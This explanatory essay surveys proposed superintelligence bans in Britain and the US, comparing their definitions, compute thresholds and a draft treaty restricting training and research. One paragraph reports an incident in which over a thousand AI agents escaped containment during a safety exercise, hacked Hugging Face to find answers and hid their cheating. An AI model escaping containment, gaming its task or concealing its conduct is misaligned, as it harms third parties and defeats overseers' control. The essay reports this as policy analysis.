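# What a ban on superintelligence would and would not cover, and the case for regulating industry conduct

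## What is a ban on advanced AI, and who has proposed one?

A ban on superintelligence is a law or treaty that forbids building artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people. Campaigners first called for one in open letters. In September 2026, members of the British Parliament and the United States Congress introduced bills for such a ban about two weeks apart. Neither bill has become law, and neither has its government's support.

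### What the terms mean

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to persuasion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable, roughly matching humans across most of those tasks. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* still described both as theoretical in September 2026. But when OpenAI released its Astra model that month, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. President Donald Trump has said he will call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, so an American speech praising superintelligence may be about ordinary chatbots.

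A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A specialised AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. The American bill sets the threshold for its pause at 10²⁵ operations, which would take one such chip more than 300 years, or ten thousand chips about twelve days. Training compute is a convenient legal trigger because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows for certain what the model will be able to do.

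A ban, in the strict sense, forbids an activity whatever precautions anyone takes. The British *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, explicitly bars a developer accused of intentionally working towards superintelligence from arguing in defence that the work was meant to do good or that it followed a voluntary safety code. A moratorium, or pause, is a ban that ends on a stated date or when a stated condition is met. Ordinary regulation allows the activity but attaches duties to it, such as testing, licensing or reporting.

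The line between these categories is not always clear, because a pause lasts until its condition is met. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres, the warehouses of computers used to train and run models. Their bill, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, would keep the halt in place until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium". If Congress never passed such a law, the pause would be permanent.

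### Five things a rule can attach to

Lawmakers who want to prevent a harm have to choose what to regulate. AI proposals use five targets, all familiar from regulation outside AI.

Some rules apply to a capability. In many countries, an electric bicycle counts as a motor vehicle if its motor can push it past a set speed, however slowly its owner rides. Others restrict an input. Pharmacies, for example, limit how many packets of certain cold tablets a customer may buy, because the tablets contain an ingredient of methamphetamine. A rule on an activity makes the act itself an offence, such as distilling spirits at home without a licence, even if nobody drinks them. A rule on a use bans one way of using an object, such as texting on a phone while driving, but leaves the object legal. Other rules apply to a company. Regulators make the largest banks hold extra capital because of their size, on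 top of what their loans require.

ControlAI's draft combines the first three. It would outlaw AI systems with a specified dangerous capability. It would regulate an input, computing power, by requiring major suppliers to keep a register of their customers. It would also outlaw research aimed at having AI systems carry out AI research largely by themselves. It imposes no duties on a developer merely for being large and does not single out harmful uses of everyday AI.

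None of the five fits a harm exactly. The limit on cold tablets is overinclusive because it burdens people who only have colds, and underinclusive because it misses methamphetamine made another way. Limits on chips or training compute have both faults. Drafters use them anyway because inspectors can count chips but have no comparable way to measure intelligence.

### From open letters to the 2025 Statement

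The modern campaign began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The companies carried on, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), which covered a later petition from the institute.

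The second attempt, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, dropped the fixed term. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which should end only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when there is also "strong public buy-in".

People who welcomed the Statement did not agree on what to call it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presented it as a call for a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell alongside a remark by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that experts "want to ban it". By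 the definitions above, the Statement calls for a moratorium because it includes conditions for ending the prohibition. But it names no body to decide when scientists have reached consensus or the public has bought in, and the choice of that body would matter a good deal.

The signatories are unusually varied. They include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI research; Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple; Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The number of signatories later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

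The lack of detail probably made such a list possible. The Statement contains no compute limit, no enforcement agency and no penalties. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended this in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He took the Statement's purpose to be creating common knowledge, so that people who oppose building superintelligence under present conditions know how many others do too, and he thought this need not involve asking for any particular policy. That seems a fair reading, but it makes a signature on the Statement weak evidence of support for any given bill.

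### The British bill

In January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked ministers in Britain's House of Lords whether they planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its help, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, another Labour peer, wanted assurance that the government had no plan to suppress such development. He argued that inquiry and discovery are deeply ingrained in the human psyche, in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The following week, the government said it would legislate "where necessary" and without stifling innovation, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026).

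Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had worked with ControlAI on a narrower proposal, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which would have let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it. On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom, restrict work that leads towards it, and oblige the government to seek an international ban. Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control, and that one built in Britain would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

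Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers among them. The signatories range from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Zac Goldsmith, and include Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories also want Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to pursue a treaty. Sobel has cited a larger coalition of over 125 parliamentarians, but its members back ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, a looser demand than this bill's.

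The government refused, telling reporters that a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The day before Sobel spoke, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had described the government's own programme to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Narayan promised £115 million for work on AI-related biological threats and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), along with security guidance for organisations that deploy them. Narayan also said that no country can deal with these risks alone. Sobel's side agrees, and sees a national ban as the first step to a treaty.

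Without ministers' support, the bill has little chance of passing. Parliament very rarely passes private members' bills, which are brought by MPs outside the government, because ministers control most of the time for debate. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Bills that start this way usually queue behind others on the few days set aside for private members' bills. The Commons listed this one for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November, but that does not guarantee it will be debated.

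Pressure for some kind of law has continued all the same. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including incident reporting, controls on training and a "power to stop". Such a power falls well short of Sobel's bill, since a minister could hold it for years without using it.

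### The American bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office justifies the bill partly by citing the AI security incidents that several developers had disclosed over the summer.

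The bill contains all three kinds of rule. It would ban superintelligence permanently. It would pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It would then regulate advanced AI, and any company building or selling it would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also have to seek agreements to stop superintelligence abroad.

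Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrain. Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who stressed that the view was personal. Their endorsements show that some insiders are worried, but are little evidence of how common the worry is among their colleagues.

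The most powerful opponent is Trump, who told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said the United States was ahead of China in the AI race. Casar acknowledged a related objection, from people in the industry and elsewhere, that America should not restrict itself before other countries do. Some people who share the sponsors' fears have not endorsed the ban either. One of them, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach."

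In September the Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to unite around much milder rules. Democrats won Congress in the November midterm elections, but that may not help much. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill, and a later version would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Giella reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech around the start of December and asked colleagues to pass both the pause and the ban.

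### What is in dispute

People disagree partly about what these bans would cover. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and praises medical breakthroughs, but whether the bill allows them depends on what exactly it prohibits. Critics also say a ban neglects other concerns. Axios reports the view that talk of an AI apocalypse is itself a form of hype for the industry, and that society should focus on how the technology affects people now.

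The remaining question is whether it would be better to regulate the conduct of companies and users than the technology. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, two other members of Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams pointed out that those guidelines would be voluntary. Casar objects to voluntary commitments on the grounds that no other industry works that way. His objection supports binding rules, but it does not by itself support a ban.

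## How do the proposals define superintelligence?

The definition of superintelligence determines who could go to prison under these bills, and the drafters have not agreed on one. Some prohibit AI from reaching a set level of ability relative to people. Others define superintelligence by the damage a system could do, whether or not it thinks better than people. The American bill uses both tests and makes a system illegal if it meets either one.

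### Comparing AI with people

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement has the strictest definition. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A model that outperformed every mathematician but was worse at negotiating than a good human negotiator would not qualify, nor would one that outperformed everyone at nearly everything by a small margin.

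The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which uses the looser comparison, is a few weeks older. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it as S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. To count as superintelligence under the bill, AI must have three characteristics. It must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives in open-ended environments, it must "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and it must potentially be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control. Requiring all three narrows the definition, but the words "potentially" and "could plausibly" widen it, as does a clause covering any AI that someone could easily modify to have all three.

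Hawley and Blumenthal could define superintelligence loosely because S. 2938 does not ban it. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would study how close the tested systems were coming to superintelligence and draw up options for Congress, up to and including nationalisation. Too broad a definition would mainly make the programme's report longer.

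A year after S. 2938, Sanders and Casar proposed a criminal law with a similar definition. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September 2026, covers any system that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This follows S. 2938 nearly word for word, but replaces "most" with "a broad range" and drops the requirements of autonomy and self-modification. Both changes widen the definition, the first because a broad range of tasks could be well under half of them. A statement from Sanders' office on the same day, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, instead describes the targets as systems that "surpass human intelligence". That is a higher threshold than matching human performance, and the best models of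 late 2026 may well fall between the two.

The bill that the sponsors introduced on 23 September seems to use the stricter threshold. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti, who had the bill before other reporters, describes one that "exceeds human cognitive ability" in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Roll Call also uses "exceeds". None mentions matching. If they are right, the sponsors raised the threshold in two ways in under three weeks, from matching to exceeding and from a broad range of tasks to most of them. The sponsors probably did drop "match", but these are paraphrases, and a reporter could easily shorten "match or exceed" to "exceeds".

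Even the stricter wording leaves much undefined. The Statement specifies all humans, but the legal drafts refer only to "human" performance. That could mean the performance of an ordinary adult, which is a much lower standard than that of the leading specialist in each field, or it could mean that of a well-run company of specialists, which is higher still. "Most domains or tasks" is also hard to apply, because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks and so nobody can say what counts as most of them. Two courts could reach different verdicts about the same model on the same evidence if one counted each branch of mathematics as a domain and the other counted mathematics once.

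### Defining superintelligence by the harm it could do

The American bill's other test doesn't compare the system with people. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Cappelletti and Stan each say that the test in the introduced bill also covers destroying humanity. "Undermining" is an odd word to use, because a competent disinformation campaign undermines a government in the everyday sense. A judge would probably read the word in light of "the disempowerment of humanity", which it illustrates, but a defendant facing 20 years in prison couldn't be sure of that.

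ControlAI's bill, which Alex Sobel introduced in the Commons, defines superintelligence without comparing it to people. Under section 3, it is an AI system that could seriously harm national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft does not make clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four or only one of them. It defines an "AI system" as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, which includes most modern AI.

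Section 3 defines superintelligence by what a system can do, regardless of how intelligent it is or what its owner intends. Strangely, a specialised hacking program that could disable Britain's air defences would legally be a superintelligence even if it could not write a sentence. The ban also binds the Crown, so it would apply to the Ministry of Defence. A British cyber-weapon capable of paralysing a foreign army could presumably paralyse the British army too, in which case the ban would cover it.

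Section 3 is narrow in other respects. Its list of authorities omits Parliament, the courts and the health service, and the damage has to come from a system's ability to overcome a listed authority. An AI whose only dangerous capability was designing a lethal virus would arguably fall outside the definition, though the draft separately restricts that capability as a precursor, meaning something that leads towards superintelligence.

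Explaining the bill to MPs, Sobel described an entity "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", according to Pinsent Masons. None of those abilities appears in section 3. The bill is probably better without them, because a developer could avoid a law against self-replicating AI by building a system that does not copy itself.

Sobel's earlier "kill switch" amendment also describes AI by the harm it could do, but read literally, it does not define superintelligence. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would require ministers to report to Parliament every six months. The report must consider, among other topics, the development of AI that can act alone to undermine national security, evade human oversight and destabilise international relations, and the amendment counts systems that people call "superintelligent AI"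 among these. This makes superintelligent AI one example of a broader category. ControlAI presents the wording as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere, but no power or penalty depends on it.

A minister could shut down a data centre only in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer networks, and that the failure poses a catastrophic risk. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar measure in the Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. A power of this kind would not need a definition of superintelligence, but it could not be used until a serious failure had already happened.

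### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

These definitions have become harder to follow because the US government has adopted Trump's habit of calling all AI "superintelligence". In September, Trump told delegates at the United Nations that "whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. A week later he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI.

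The order would not change what the Sanders and Casar bill prohibits, since the bill has its own definition, but it does affect the argument about the bill. To someone who has picked up the White House usage, a "ban on superintelligence" sounds like a ban on chatbots and medical imaging software. The same person could see a government programme to promote Super Intelligence and conclude that the government is trying to build what Sanders fears. Polls on banning superintelligence have become harder to interpret for the same reason, unless the question defines the term.

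### Four test cases

A definition is easier to judge when there is something to apply it to. Four cases bring out most of the differences.

The first case is the strongest AI that the public could use in late 2026, such as OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Claude. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The second case is a program that is far better than any person at a single job, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. The third is thousands of ordinary AI agents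 working together. The fourth is a model that is harmless while it only produces text but becomes dangerous once somebody connects it to tools such as a web browser, a bank account or the controls of a laboratory.

| Definition | Strongest public models | Chess or protein program | Thousands of ordinary agents | Model dangerous only with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Statement | No | No | Only if the group counts as one AI and outperforms everyone | No, unless it also outperforms everyone |
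| S. 2938 (2025) | Arguable | No | Possibly | Yes, if it has all three traits once connected |
| US sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | Arguably yes | No | Possibly, under either test | Yes, if the tools let it disempower humanity |
| US bill, 23 September 2026, as reported | Depends which people it must beat | No | Possibly, under either test | Yes, if the tools let it destroy or disempower humanity |
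| UK bill, section 3 | Probably not | No | Yes, if together they could overcome the listed authorities | Yes, once it has the tools |
| UK "kill switch" amendment (reporting duty only) | Probably not | No | Only if together they could do all three listed things | Only with the tools |

The definitions differ most sharply over the strongest public models. If Astra counts as AGI, as OpenAI's president has suggested, it already met the "match or exceed" test on the day Sanders and Casar published it, and their summary described a ban on a product that OpenAI was already selling or about to sell. Under the reported wording of the introduced bill, the answer depends on whether the models are compared with ordinary adults or with the best specialists. They probably exceed an ordinary adult at most work with text and numbers, but it is much less clear whether they exceed the best specialist in every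 field. The Riemann proof cannot settle that, because it belongs to one field and because Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The proof is irrelevant to the British test, which depends on whether the same model could break into a police or military network and do serious damage there. Sobel's own speech described a system that powerful as something yet to be built.

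None of the six definitions covers the chess and protein programs, which partly supports the sponsors' assurances about specialised scientific AI. The comparison tests exempt these programs because they are narrow, and would exempt any narrow program, however dangerous. The British bill exempts them because they cannot overcome an army or a police force. A specialised hacking program would also be exempt under the comparison tests, but might not be under section 3 of the British bill.

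The third case is a real incident. Axios recounts that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and coordination. The agents attacked one company and came nowhere near disempowering humanity, so the incident would not have made them a superintelligence under any of these texts. But it is a reminder that a group may have an ability that no single member has, and the drafts were mostly written with a single system in mind.

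Whether a group of AI agents can count as superintelligence depends on each proposal's wording. The U.S. bill S. 2938 defines an "AI system" as a particular model, program or tool, which would seem to exclude a group of agents. However, its definition of superintelligence uses the wider term "artificial intelligence", meaning a technology, and so might cover a thousand copies of one model. Section 3 of the British bill covers any AI "system", and a coordinated group could be one. The kill switch amendment has a more serious gap, because it treats an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Agents that broke out of a developer's private test would not meet that condition, so a minister could not use the shutdown power against them, whatever they were doing.

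A model with tools raises the question of whether the tools count as part of the system. On its own, such a model might plan a catastrophe but could not carry one out, and the American harm test requires both. Once a customer connects the tools, the combination may qualify, even though the model is unchanged. S. 2938 deals with this fairly well, because it covers what the AI can enable "a device or software" to do. In the summary by Sanders and Casar, the wording "easily be modified" might also cover this case if attaching a tool counts as modifying the model, but it applies only to the comparison with people, not to the harm test.

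Under ControlAI's draft, the system to examine is clearly the assembled one, but the company that supplied the bare model might still be liable. Section 7 makes it an offence to facilitate the development of a superintelligence through "reckless disregard" of the risk. A company that sold a capable model with no thought for what customers might attach to it could have trouble showing that it had properly considered that risk.

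### Can a law ban something that nobody can define?

Critics object that Parliament or Congress cannot sensibly ban something that does not exist and that experts cannot define. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded some of this in December 2025, telling Parliament that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about both AGI and superintelligence, but added that the possibility of their development must be taken seriously, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

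The objection is strongest in criminal law. The British bill allows prison terms up to life, and people are entitled to know what is illegal before they can be imprisoned for it. American courts strike down criminal statutes that are too vague to give fair notice. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes carrying a serious potential risk of injury. It did so partly because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk, instead of looking at what the defendant had done. A court would face a similar problem if it had to decide whether a model "can" disempower humanity when the model has never tried.

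Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to the American bill. Its author, Del Schlangen, complains that the bill would outlaw systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Schlangen also notes that "recursive self-improvement", the process of AI building better AI that Casar most wants to stop, appears once in the bill and is not defined. The article's main charge is that AI already in use has traits on the bill's list of banned precursors. This is compatible with the complaint that superintelligence does not exist, because the bill's definition of superintelligence can cover nothing on the market while its separate list of precursors covers a great deal.

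The half of the objection about existence is much weaker than the other. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, answered it with the example of embryo research in a Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, and another peer then took up the example. In the 1980s a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, long before anyone could keep one alive in a laboratory for that long. The rule became an international standard. Parliament likewise banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, which nobody had achieved.

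Those precedents are a weaker answer to the other half of the objection. The 14-day limit was easy to define because days can be counted. The cloning law was just as definite: it forbade placing in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Warnock's committee could set its limit years ahead because it already knew the unit of measurement. People who want to ban superintelligence have no such unit, and they have tried three ways of defining it without one.

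The British bill defines superintelligence by the harm a system can do. This spares a court from measuring intelligence, but it is still hard to establish what a system can do, since a developer could not safely test whether a model can defeat the police by letting it try. ControlAI's draft partly avoids this problem by attaching the main offence to the development work rather than the finished system. A developer is guilty if the work was designed to produce a superintelligence, or if there was a substantial risk that it would and the developer unreasonably ignored it. The court presumes a substantial risk where the work has materially improved one of the listed precursor skills, such as hacking. Prosecutors would therefore seldom need to prove that a superintelligence existed. This is useful because a system that fully met the definition in section 3 could frustrate the officers sent to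 enforce the separate ban on operating one.

A definition based on harm arguably also reflects people's worries better. An AI that outperformed everyone at essentially everything could almost certainly get round a police force, so the British definition should cover whatever the 2025 Statement was written to stop. It also covers things the Statement's definition does not, such as the hacking program, including some that few people would call superintelligence. Prosecutors and judges would have to leave those alone.

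Another answer is to have a regulator fill in the details and keep them up to date. The British bill fixes the definition of superintelligence, but the Secretary of State would write much of the detail on precursors and could set test methods and thresholds. A result above a threshold would count as evidence against a developer but would not be conclusive. The Secretary of State would also have to publish the evidence and reasoning behind the required precautions, and review them at least every six months.

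The American bill would give a similar job to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before releasing a system publicly. This is a strong reply to the objection about fair notice, because a company that can get an official answer in advance has less reason to complain that the law was unclear.

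Under delegation, the rules depend heavily on who holds the office. A minister who thought superintelligence was science fiction could write minimal rules, and one who was frightened of it could restrict much of the software industry. S. 2938 contains a safeguard that the other drafters might have adopted. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the "advanced" AI systems that must undergo testing, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This protects against overreach, though Congress moves more slowly than AI develops.

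The last approach is to make developers prove that their systems are safe. The 2025 Statement does this through its conditions for lifting the prohibition, which Sanders's Senate office (2026) quoted in the March draft of the data centre moratorium. Under such a rule, doubt about what a system can do counts against the developer. Regulators treat new medicines in much the same way. The manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe and effective, so the law doesn't need to define a dangerous drug.

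Somebody still has to decide which systems need the proof, and the American bill uses its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is only loosely related to intelligence. There is also no agreement on what would count as proof. If Sobel is right that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, no developer could meet the standard today, so what looks like a licensing rule would in practice be a ban.

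## What must be stopped before superintelligence exists?

A law that banned only finished superintelligence would probably come too late. Any system that met the British definition could get round the police. Developers also learn most of what a model can do by testing it after training, so a company could build an illegal system by accident. The serious drafts therefore also restrict precursors, meaning the computing power, abilities and research that lead towards superintelligence.

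The problem is worse because a trained model is a file that can be copied, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Once a dangerous model was in circulation, inspectors would have to keep checking what people were running on their computers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that it is much easier to check whether anyone is training a new one. They cite the international protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology early, but it only forbids states to use or transfer such weapons. A treaty on superintelligence would also have to forbid building and testing if a single system might cause a catastrophe.

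### The treaty draft's limits on training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to organise inspections.

The draft lets anyone carry out a training run of less than 10²² operations without approval. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit the code, the training data and an estimate of the computation in advance, and may use only methods on an approved list. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing before it starts. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks these limits is trying to create superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent.

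Companies passed the upper limit some time ago. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, partly because developers have published many of them for anyone to download, but further training of any existing model could not exceed 10²³ operations. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. It obliged the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of warships.

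Scher and colleagues admit that their numbers are guesses. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit low because they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

Inspectors can enforce any of this only if they know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips and bring it under monitoring at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely.

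The draft pairs 16 chips with those training limits because of how long a cluster that size would take to reach them. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. Sixteen chips then perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They need 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, to reach 10²², and a hundred times as long, about four years, to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues get half those times because they assume less precise arithmetic, which an H100 can do twice as fast. On either assumption, somebody with an unmonitored cluster could enter the range that needs approval within weeks but would need years to reach the banned one.

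The limit on retraining existing models is easier to evade. By the same calculation, 16 chips reach 10²³ operations in about five months, or ten weeks at the faster rate. A small group could download a powerful model and illegally retrain it without owning enough chips to need monitoring.

Smaller clusters would also be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 "may start to become quite difficult". So the 16-chip rule would depend heavily on sales records, whistleblowers and owners who obey the law. That may be enough for private companies, but it is less reassuring when a government wants to hide its own project.

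### Why the treaty would also restrict research

A compute threshold weakens as programmers find better ways to train models. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous ability requires 5 × 10²⁵ operations today, which is 50 times the treaty's upper limit, that requirement would fall to the limit in about 3.6 years at the same rate (log 50 ÷ log 3). A developer could then reach the dangerous ability without exceeding the limit.

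| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s that can do what 16 do today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 16 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 0.2 |

The right-hand column is more awkward for a government because, to keep the same degree of control, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips within three years, and home computers some time after that. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

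Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress would. Another advance of that size would halve the 3.6 years. Researchers might also develop a different kind of AI that needed far less computation, which would make the thresholds nearly useless.

The draft therefore restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, and into ways of spreading training across many small sites. It also restricts work on designing and manufacturing more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which restricted projects may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work.

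Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that it is unavoidable here because AI improves through both computation and algorithms, and limiting only one would let AI keep improving through the other. They are right, because a treaty that set thresholds on computation without restricting research would last only a few years, unless the parties kept lowering the thresholds until they covered ordinary computers.

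It is less clear that such restrictions would survive in court. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out independently. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could consider whether the law violates freedom of speech. Nuclear weapons design is also a narrower subject than machine learning, which universities around the world teach to undergraduates.

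In 2025, when all the researchers involved were human, Scher and colleagues estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the skills to do the restricted work. They thought this was few enough for governments to enforce the restrictions by keeping track of these people through interviews and whistleblowers.

### Getting more out of a model that already exists

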